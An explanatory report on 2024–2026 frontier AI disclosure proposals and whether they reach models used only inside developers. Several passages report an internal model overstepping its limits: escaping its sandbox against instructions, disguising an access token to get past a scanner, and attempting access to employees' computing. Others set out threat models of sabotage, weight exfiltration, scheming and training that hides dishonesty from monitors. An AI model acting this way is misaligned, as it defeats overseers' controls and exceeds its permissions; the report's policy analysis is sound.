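# Frontier AI transparency proposals and whether they cover internal AI use, 2024–2026

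## Why rules tied to public release can miss internal AI use

Frontier AI transparency rules would require the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, to disclose what those models can do and how the companies manage the risks. AI developers, policy analysts and research groups proposed such rules between 2024 and 2026, and legislators enacted some of them. Most of the proposals and laws define frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, together with their revenue or research spending. The rules address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of mass death, injury or damage, and each proposal or law sets its own thresholds for that risk.

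Many of these rules take effect when a developer releases a model to customers or the general public. But developers use their strongest models internally first, and some of those models are never released. A disclosure due at release may therefore describe a model that has already been writing code and running experiments inside the company for some time, and a model that stays internal may never trigger a disclosure.

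### Between training and release

Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The developer's staff then test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they usually train it further to refuse such requests. Other employees may start using the model well before that work is done.

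Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the testing group Apollo Research, defines it slightly more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Its main concern is the internal use of AI for AI research. Models can write the software that trains other models, help to design chips, and produce and sort training data. The study notes that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. When AI systems do AI research and development themselves, with or without human direction, this is generally called research automation. Some developers now publish figures on research automation.

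AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a company that automates their work can build its next model faster and pull further ahead of its rivals. Stix and colleagues expect this to weaken the motive for selling the best model, since a company might gain more by keeping it to itself. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and wider permissions on the company's systems. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies monitor their internal models less closely, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence points either way.

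### What developers publish, and when

The system card, a report on one model's tests, capabilities and safeguards, is the document most closely tied to release. A safety framework is more general and describes how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. A risk report is published periodically and covers the risks from all of a developer's models together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system will not cause catastrophe in a given use. A model specification sets out the goals, principles and behaviour that a developer trains a model to follow. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi credits it with laying out how the company wants its models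 to behave.

The link between system cards and release goes back to promises that developers made to the White House in 2023 to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". That wording does not require a report on a model that a developer keeps to itself. Even released models have not always had a timely report. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what’s happening with AI* noted that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Some defenders answered that the promise never required the report and the model to appear together. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in the same article that developers should instead disclose a capability close to when they notice it, so that other people have time to prepare.

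### METR's argument of January 2025

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research group that tests frontier models, argues against relying on checks at release. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through trials before selling them. This makes sense because the main danger is to buyers, who face it only after the sale. METR says a powerful AI model is different because merely possessing it, or using it in-house, can endanger people who never bought anything. On this view, a better comparison is with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, where strict security starts long before anyone applies the results.

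Theft is the first risk on METR's list. Someone who steals the weights can use the model to cause harm whether or not the developer ever releases it publicly. METR also notes that a developer can end the risks from customer or staff use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights. A system card published at release may describe the security around a model, but by then the weights have been exposed to theft for the whole time the model was internal. Information about security has to reach someone before training finishes, or soon afterwards, to help against theft.

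METR also worries about misuse by insiders. Employees could use a model for their own ideological or practical ends, and METR doubts that the public wants a handful of people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. A document published at release comes after employees may have used the model for months, and it may describe a different version from the one they used. The tests in a system card largely concern the customer version, which has refusals and filters. Staff may have had a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to carry out requests without those restraints. A card with detailed information about what customers can get from the model could therefore still contain very little about what employees could have done with it before release.

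A model could also cause harm before release by acting on its own. METR describes how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could sabotage further research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. Automating research makes late disclosure a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues consider a company that unknowingly hands its research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and that gathers resources and influence as it works. If the system has helped build its successor by the time the company releases it, outsiders receive its system card after it has already compromised the successor.

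In January 2025, METR was arguing about what could happen and cited no incident of any of these kinds. It called testing before release likely necessary but insufficient, since such testing can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of weapons. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to monitor that use, and to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up and how to handle internal risks. It also asked for stronger whistleblower protection so that outsiders could trust the result.

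METR raised a real objection to its own case for early disclosure. Publishing security details can help an attacker, and keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. METR responds with an analogy to software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw discloses it responsibly but does not have to announce it the same day. That seems right, but it leaves open who should be told before the public announcement.

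### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described a model acting against instructions inside the company. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 20 May that the same internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That announcement did not mention any unwanted behaviour.

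OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, it gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions are to submit them on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, as a pull request (a proposal to add code to a project). The model followed the contest's instructions, which meant getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. It spent about an hour finding a vulnerability that let it through. Earlier models had stopped at that point.

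In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions and can halt the session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gave no numbers. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason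 to log in to other employees' computing resources, and failed. OpenAI had restored limited access "several weeks" before it published anything.

Outsiders could see the code almost at once, but they learned only later how it came to be posted. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but contestants had already read it, and six successive records cite it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published on 14 May, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 already held one of those records, at 2,930 steps. The pull request must therefore have been public by that date, six days before OpenAI announced the geometry result and at least 67 days before it explained that its model had broken out of a sandbox to post the code. Since OpenAI closed the request quickly, its staff very probably knew of the post when they announced the proof.

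The model was still unreleased in July, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* noted, so a rule tied to release would have required nothing. OpenAI presented its account as a lesson for the field and cited no legal duty to publish. The harm was slight, certainly compared with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. The case is useful because OpenAI found the problem, suspended the model, altered it and put it back to work before anyone outside the company had the facts to question the decision.

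In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised the pause and OpenAI's candour, but objected that OpenAI had resumed using the model after learning to catch it more often, without removing its inclination to evade restrictions. OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored internal use had let it find these failures before they reached customers. That is a fair argument against a rule that delays all internal use until a public report is ready, but a much weaker one for telling outsiders two months late.

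### The SB 1047 veto and five questions

Proposals for narrow disclosure rules became more common from 2024, the year a more demanding approach failed in California. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to remain able to shut down models under their control. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

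Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and scale, although smaller specialised models might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Developers hold much of that evidence, which makes disclosure an appealing next step. Newsom did not discuss models that a developer uses only internally.

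Five questions about a disclosure rule determine whether it would cover such models, and OpenAI's long-horizon model is a convenient test case for each.

1. Which companies does the rule cover? OpenAI would fall under almost any definition of a frontier developer. A smaller company with a dangerous specialised model might not, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

2. Does internal deployment count? A rule about models that a company "releases" leaves the long-horizon model out. One about models that it "deploys" is open to argument, and one that names internal use settles the matter.

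3. What event makes disclosure due? Under a release trigger, OpenAI would have owed nothing by July 2026. A capability trigger makes disclosure due when a developer finds that a model has a stated ability, released or not, so everything would depend on the abilities listed. A scheduled report falls due at fixed intervals and would have caught the episode at the next date, if its terms extended to internal models. Some rules instead require a developer to report a critical safety incident, meaning a serious event such as theft of weights or loss of control of a model; a stray pull request might or might not qualify.

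4. What must the developer disclose? It could be the model's capabilities, the risks and the safeguards against them, or the extent of research automation. OpenAI's announcement in May disclosed a striking capability and left out the behaviour that came with it.

5. Who receives the information? Publication lets independent experts check a company's claims, but it also informs thieves and competitors. A government agency or an outside auditor can receive details that would be unsafe to print, and the public then has to trust that the recipient will act on them.

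## Joint proposals by analysts who disagree about regulation

Sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported it, published a joint plan for disclosure in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Part of the plan applies to models that a company has not released.

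In July 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan published a longer paper on whether rules for frontier AI should apply to models, to their uses or to the companies that build them. They too disagree about regulation, specifically about how far it should replace ordinary liability for negligence.

### Where Ball and Kokotajlo agreed

Ball began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024, as soon as its text appeared. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that later amendments had softened his opposition. He still thought the bill's liability provisions were premature, and he disliked its use of training compute to decide which models it covered. But he did not object to disclosure, and after the veto he told Lawfare that openness about safety plans was one of the bill's good ideas.

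Kokotajlo worked on policy research at OpenAI for about two years and left in April 2024, having lost hope that the company would handle powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, even though this put his vested shares at risk. After a public outcry, the company changed its policy and he kept the shares.

Kokotajlo and Ball explained their positions in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moves decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public. Ball wanted the companies to largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. Kokotajlo thought that competition leads company staff to talk themselves into taking risks, while Ball thought the companies were fairly responsible.

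They also differed on how hard it will be to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Ball leaned towards thinking that developers could get by with fixing problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo compared the task to rocketry. SpaceX can learn from test rockets that explode as long as nobody is on board, but it has to be far more careful with a crewed launch. He thought AI would reach the equivalent of a crewed launch when a company put a system in charge of its data centres and research.

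Neither Ball nor Kokotajlo could settle these questions from outside, because a few companies do most frontier research and publish little of it. They warned in TIME that a company could build a system of "world-changing capability" more or less in secret, with only its own staff and perhaps the top of the US government aware of it. Kokotajlo doubted that a company with such a system would want to sell access to it, a doubt Stix and colleagues later shared. Ball favored disclosure as an alternative to heavier rules, while Kokotajlo saw it as preparation for them.

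The article proposes four measures, any of which could be a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment:

- Developers would disclose major new capabilities while a model is still in development.
- They would publish model specifications.
- They would publish safety cases for their internal models, with redactions where necessary.
- Employees who report dangers or broken rules would have legal protection.

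### Disclosing a capability before release

Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. It would disclose only that the model had reached the capability and could keep the method secret. The AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could publish the notice without naming the company.

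Ball gave an example on The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic's safety framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and its models were then at level 2. If Anthropic became convinced that one of its models had reached level 3 for the first time, it would tell the public and the government. This only works if the company has a published framework, so Ball said the rule should require one.

The duty applies whether or not a model is released, because developers discover what a model can do during training and internal testing. An anonymous notice without technical details would also be of very little use to a thief, which largely addresses the security concern METR raised a few months later.

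However, the developer writes the framework, so it decides which capabilities count as major. It could list very few, set high thresholds, or move a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. Ball accepted that companies would have to revise their plans, since a lot changes in a year of AI development, and asked only that they explain the revisions. If the levels are broad, a company that has announced level 3 could build several much stronger models without reaching level 4, and it would not have to give notice of any of them. Test results can also be ambiguous, and a company that cannot rule out a capability might reasonably claim not to have observed it.

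Anonymity makes a notice harder for outsiders to judge because each company has its own framework, and a reader who does not know which company reached a threshold cannot look up what it means. Using the company's own terms in the notice could reveal its identity, as "AI Safety Level 3" would for Anthropic. The institute would need a common scale for all developers, and the article does not provide one.

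The measure also sets no date for testing. A company that delays the relevant test also delays when it "first observes" anything, and its staff could use the model for months in the meantime. A requirement to test before widespread internal use, which METR asked developers to accept, would close most of this gap.

Even with a prompt notice, the public would not learn how the company uses the model. If the framework lists the ability to automate AI research, the public would learn that some company has a model with that ability, but not whether the model runs a tenth of that company's experiments or nearly all of them. If the framework does not list the ability, the public would not learn that any company has such a model.

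OpenAI could probably have complied with the proposal without disclosing what its long-horizon model did. Safety frameworks do not usually measure the ability to write a geometry proof. They do measure hacking skill, and the model needed some to escape its sandbox, but perhaps not enough to cross a threshold. The proposal also covers models' abilities but not their inclination to evade restrictions.

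### Whistleblowers in place of inspectors

The TIME article uses the last version of SB 1047 as its starting point for protecting employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks. Ball regards these protections as essential because his scheme has no government audits. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, the government will probably find out only if an employee reports it.

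Ball and Kokotajlo agreed in the Cognitive Revolution interview that employees should report privately to a government body, such as the Department of Justice or the AI Safety Institute. Because an employee often cannot back up a claim without revealing company secrets, Ball would protect employees from lawsuits if they go to the government, but not if they publish those secrets. Kokotajlo thought this protection would make a real difference. Some people had advised him to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and criticise the company anyway, because they thought it would never dare to sue. He had wanted to be legally in the clear, and he expected many others to speak up only if the law allowed it.

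In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company is using a model for most of its research when it discovers that the model is sometimes dishonest, despite being trained to be honest. Stopping would mean falling behind its rivals. Somebody suggests penalising the dishonest answers in further training until the monitors find no more. That might make the model honest, or teach it to hide its dishonesty better. Kokotajlo did not want a few people with a large financial interest to make that choice alone, and he wanted an employee who thought it dangerous to be able to ask government experts. A capability notice would not reveal this case, because the model has not gained any new ability.

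The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked how a company might get around the whistleblower protection, for example by pushing out the employees most likely to complain or telling fewer people what it was doing. Ball conceded that rules often worsen the problem they address. He said he was betting on the roughly 250 people who matter most at these companies, because he believed many of them had integrity and would be very hard for their employers to lose. Kokotajlo called whistleblower protection worthwhile but "definitely not a total solution".

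Labenz's second worry is the more serious one for internal models, because the fewest employees know about the most sensitive projects. Ball said companies were already restricting information internally for security reasons. Labenz also wanted outside testers, and Kokotajlo agreed. Ball preferred private evaluators such as METR, because he expected government testers to police offensive language and neglect catastrophic risks.

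### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies rather than to individual models. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. These thresholds were a proxy for danger, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable.

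OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, weakened that assumption. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it did better when given more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A compute threshold can therefore miss capable models. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also covers more models that are far from the frontier.

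Lawmakers would also have to define training compute, which automated research makes especially difficult. A developer could use a regulated model to discover a better design, then train a new model on that design with less compute than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the new model because a regulated model helped design it, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. They think a legislature could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reasons to keep models just under the threshold. As automated research makes training more efficient, a compute threshold will become less useful for identifying a company's best internal models.

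Rules on particular uses have other problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which even a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the site's algorithm. A model may also learn to deceive during training, before anyone uses it, and its users would be unlikely to notice.

They prefer the way American law regulates banks to the way it regulates drugs. A drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so many rules apply to the bank itself and depend on its size. They see a frontier developer as more like a bank, because it changes its models all the time and their safety depends partly on its security, monitoring and staff.

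One threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had trained a model. They also describe a compromise in which the law covers a company once it has trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing, and then applies to all the company's risky activities. They offer these figures as illustrations and leave the final choice to legislators.

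### What a company-wide rule would cover

Once the law covers a company, nobody has to decide whether a given model is new or whether the company has released it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying", and on how it tested for them. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or seriously increase the risk of severe harm, including a decision to adopt a new training method.

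This goes further than the 2024 article in ways that matter for internal use. Developers would have to describe their tests, so a company that had avoided testing would have to say so or leave an obvious gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to companies whose models show dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to look for them. Adding dangerous tendencies would also cover OpenAI's long-horizon model, but the paper does not specify the interval that would determine how soon OpenAI would have had to report.

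Some internal risks come more from a developer's conduct than from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might privately use a model to trade on financial markets, or combine a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot. Most relevant to research automation, it might let a misaligned model build new models or oversee its research, so that one failure spreads to everything that model works on. Ball and Ramakrishnan include "high-stakes internal deployments" among the activities that developers might have to disclose.

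The paper does not propose requiring companies to report how much research AI systems carry out. A company that gradually handed over more of its experiments to AI systems might never make a decision large enough to report, and could describe its models' capabilities accurately without mentioning the change. The paper also leaves open whether the public, the government or some other body would receive the reports. Its sample rule on model specifications covers only models available to the public.

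### Evasion and smaller developers

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tricks. Banking law has a test for whether companies are under common control, and labour law has one for whether separate firms really operate as one. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to spot. This is a good answer for companies with a common owner, though a lawmaker would still need to write such a test into the statute.

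Smaller developers are a harder problem because, if dangerous capabilities spread, a company spending far less than $1 billion might build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Newsom had raised much the same objection to SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, such as deception by unusually capable agents, and that society will still need to understand the most advanced systems. That is a reason to regulate the largest developers, but it doesn't address the risk from smaller ones, for which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

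Research automation could widen this gap. If AI systems find much cheaper ways to train models, a company might reach the frontier while spending less than the threshold. That does not look likely soon, since automated research itself uses a lot of computing, but it would mean that a spending threshold also needs occasional revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such revisions to be less frequent than for a compute threshold and easier for legislators to manage.

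### What Ball and Kokotajlo have said since

Kokotajlo later used the AI Futures Project to call for much fuller disclosure. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the Carnegie paper but before it appeared. He spent five months there and was the main staff author of the government's AI Action Plan.

After leaving, he told 80,000 Hours that he supported SB 53, the California bill that followed SB 1047. Because of the o1 model, he had come to expect capabilities to improve quickly, and he also understood the earlier bill's supporters better. He still objected to SB 53's compute threshold and predicted that such thresholds would "age really poorly".

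In that interview he called automated AI research a certainty, and noted that since at least GPT-4, developers had used each model to help make the next. But he expected shortages of computing power and diminishing returns to slow it, and he did not think a fully automated researcher was close. He returned to the subject in February 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions.

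Ball's ideas about who should receive information have also developed. He told 80,000 Hours that private organisations, chartered and occasionally audited by the government, might supervise AI developers much as officials supervise banks. A bank supervisor can warn a bank about a practice that breaks no rule but might become a problem, then check on it six months later. Such a supervisor could ask an AI developer about its internal models at any time. But bank supervision is secret by design, and the 2024 article objected to a situation in which only companies and a few officials know what exists. Ball's scheme would inform more people, but not necessarily the public.

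By June 2026, Ball himself was saying in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that government rules take effect at public release, while many of the important decisions will concern internal deployments. He was generalising, since SB 53 has some provisions on internal use. He also criticised a federal plan for voluntary testing before release, under which intelligence agencies would use classified standards to test models the public does not know about. He expected AI research to speed up fairly smoothly, but thought even a 10 or 20 per cent chance of a sudden leap was enough reason to plan now and decide in advance what would count as a warning sign.

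Ball gave the interview shortly before starting at OpenAI, where his new team was to work on frontier AI policy. He said he could not get much further on questions about internal deployment without seeing a developer's work from inside. He had secured the right to publish without OpenAI's review, but any of his proposed rules would cover the company. He said he did not yet have inside knowledge of its plans.

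## What developers asked the US government for in 2025, and OpenAI's later position

The AI Action Plan that Ball helped to write at the White House began with a request for public comments, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on 6 February 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Companies and the public had until 15 March to reply, and thousands did. The notice allowed officials to reuse the text of any submission in the plan without attribution.

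Trump had recently revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and his officials said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, observed that Anthropic had framed its concerns about AI risks in terms of national security. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The companies were writing for officials who had already made their preferences clear, so a company that left out a subject did not necessarily oppose action on it.

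### Government testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wanted the federal government to be able to test frontier models, but they differed on whether companies should ever be required to take part.

Anthropic (2025) came closest to asking for a legal duty. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was becoming more useful for some parts of biological weapons development, but it thought the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence itself. It wanted the government to be able to assess "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for its national security uses and misuses. It also asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, with which it had a voluntary testing agreement,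 and to give testers access to classified computing. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, or whether a company would have to test a model before its own staff used it.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, set out the company's proposal for the government to work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Department of Commerce would give companies a single point of contact, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute, and federal agencies would offer testing at their secure sites. Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some state laws.

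Google also wanted voluntary evaluations. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) proposed that a developer's home government test the most capable models and that other countries accept the results, an approach it called "test once, run everywhere". Google worried that foreign governments would demand repeated tests before allowing American products into their markets. Its proposal gives a company a reason to have a model tested before selling it, but no reason to submit one it plans to use only internally.

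### What companies would disclose, and to whom

Anthropic asked the administration to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test models, and how they protect them from theft. It hoped they would arrive at "a common standard of information disclosure", which would help the federal government get the information it needed. Information about development could cover models that nobody outside the company has used. However, Anthropic asked only for encouragement, set no deadline for sharing, and did not ask companies to publish the information.

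Companies that joined OpenAI's scheme would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and the government would protect whatever they shared. Lehane did not propose a duty to disclose, so a company could show officials an unreleased model through the scheme or say nothing about it and still comply.

Google stated its objections most directly. Under the heading "Avoid overbroad disclosure requirements", it asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. This is narrower than opposing all mandatory disclosure. The capability notice that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed should avoid all three objections because it leaves out the method.

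Google supported technical reports and model cards, its name for documents much like system cards. It called them "already an industry norm", although its own report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. These documents would inform a model's users and businesses that build products with it. A disclosure rule designed for those groups would have no audience in the case of an internal model, because such a model has no outside users or customers.

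In a passage about foreign rules, Google added that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. A mandatory test before internal use would be such a checkpoint, but a duty to report new capabilities need not be, because a company that has to report can keep working.

Less is known about Meta and Microsoft, the other two large developers. According to Platformer, Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models, whose weights anyone can download, and never used the word "safety". PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* reported that Microsoft asked for more electricity and public data, help training workers, and laws against deepfake fraud. PYMNTS gave each company only a few lines, too few to show what, if anything, either wrote about disclosure or internal models.

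### State law

OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. Lehane complained that 781 AI bills had been introduced in the states that year. He wanted companies in the voluntary scheme to receive "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", and gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such regulation. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant preemption.

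Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google's request was broader than OpenAI's because companies would benefit without having to join anything. Google wanted a single national framework focused on national security. PYMNTS reported a milder complaint from Meta that differing state rules raise costs and hold back innovation. Anthropic did not mention preemption.

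Under OpenAI's preemption proposal, a company could probably have avoided SB 53's provisions on internal models by joining a federal scheme that did not require it to report anything. California enacted SB 53 later in 2025.

### Internal use and research automation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each raised closely related subjects, but none mentioned the automation of AI research or the risks of using unreleased models inside a company.

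Anthropic expected AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including computer science, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It said they would be able to work alone for days or weeks and compared them to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic discussed their effects on national security and the economy, but not their obvious use in an AI developer's own research.

Some of Anthropic's recommendations would still have helped with internal models. It asked for new security standards for the computers that train and run AI, and for a direct channel between developers and intelligence agencies. These measures address theft whether or not a model is released, but they would not tell outsiders what a developer uses the model for internally. Anthropic also wanted the Census Bureau to ask businesses which tasks they perform with AI. AI developers' answers would give a rough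 measure of research automation. However, Anthropic wanted the survey to track the economy, and census statistics normally combine the answers of many firms.

Lehane wrote that the time it takes to improve an AI model "keeps decreasing". As evidence, he noted that computers once needed about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark and now need one or two. He did not suggest that AI systems were doing any of the work of improving models. He mentioned companies' "internal work" when he asked the government to reduce the barriers to such work on national security subjects.

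Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life cycle should be responsible for that step, so developers should not be liable when customers misuse a model. This principle also implies, though Google did not discuss it, that a company using its own model should bear the whole responsibility, because it is both developer and user.

### A proposal from outside the companies

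The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disliked unnecessary regulation, as the companies did, but it asked for a disclosure requirement that would begin while a model was still in development.

It argued that the government should monitor frontier capabilities in real time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that their best models were close to being able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under their own policies, the companies would have to withhold such models from the public until strong safeguards were in place. Officials who waited for public release would therefore learn late about the most dangerous capabilities.

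The foundation proposed bringing back part of Biden's revoked order. Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" models with possible military as well as civilian uses would have to disclose information to the federal government. The foundation would replace the order's computing threshold with tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, the duty might apply only to models that significantly advance the state of the art.

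The word "developing" means the requirement applies whether or not a model is released, but the new threshold creates gaps. As with Ball and Kokotajlo's notice, no obligation applies until somebody tests the model. A company that merely catches up with the leader might have no obligation, even if its security is much worse. The tests would concern weapons, so OpenAI's long-horizon model might not have crossed the threshold.

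In a separate, more flexible proposal, the foundation wanted a national security official to set up a centre to follow frontier AI around the clock, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to obtain current information from leading companies. Officials could in principle ask how much of a company's research was being done by AI systems, but they would have to think to ask, and the public might never see the answer. The only publication the foundation proposed in this area was a live tracker of the best test results from open and closed models.

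### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. According to an analysis from Georgetown Law, the plan's core is a "vague, though firm, commitment to deregulation".

In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's emphasis on stronger safety testing and security coordination, and noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. But it listed "AI development transparency standards" among the crucial next steps, which implies that the plan had not provided them. Anthropic published a draft of such standards the same month.

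Officials could learn a good deal about an unreleased model from more government testing if its developer chose to share the model. But without a disclosure standard, the developer would still decide which internal models officials saw and when.

The companies got less than they had asked for on state law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *tldr White House AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the plan did not expressly invoke preemption. Instead, the plan proposed withholding discretionary federal money from states whose AI laws were too burdensome. A state could still require developers to report on their internal models, but it might lose some federal funding.

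### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI changed its position gradually. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) still warned about a patchwork of state rules, but asked California to lead in aligning them with national standards. By June 2026, it was treating state laws as a foundation for federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the "emerging consensus" among state laws, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this approach "reverse federalism" and cited laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

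The clearest change in position came on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". The company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Eighteen months earlier, he had asked for a "purely voluntary" federal scheme and protection from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI still preferred a national standard.

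OpenAI gave the automation of AI research as a reason for its new position. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments". Reuters also connected the announcement to several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers had got into outside systems during testing. Those incidents did not depend on the models being publicly released.

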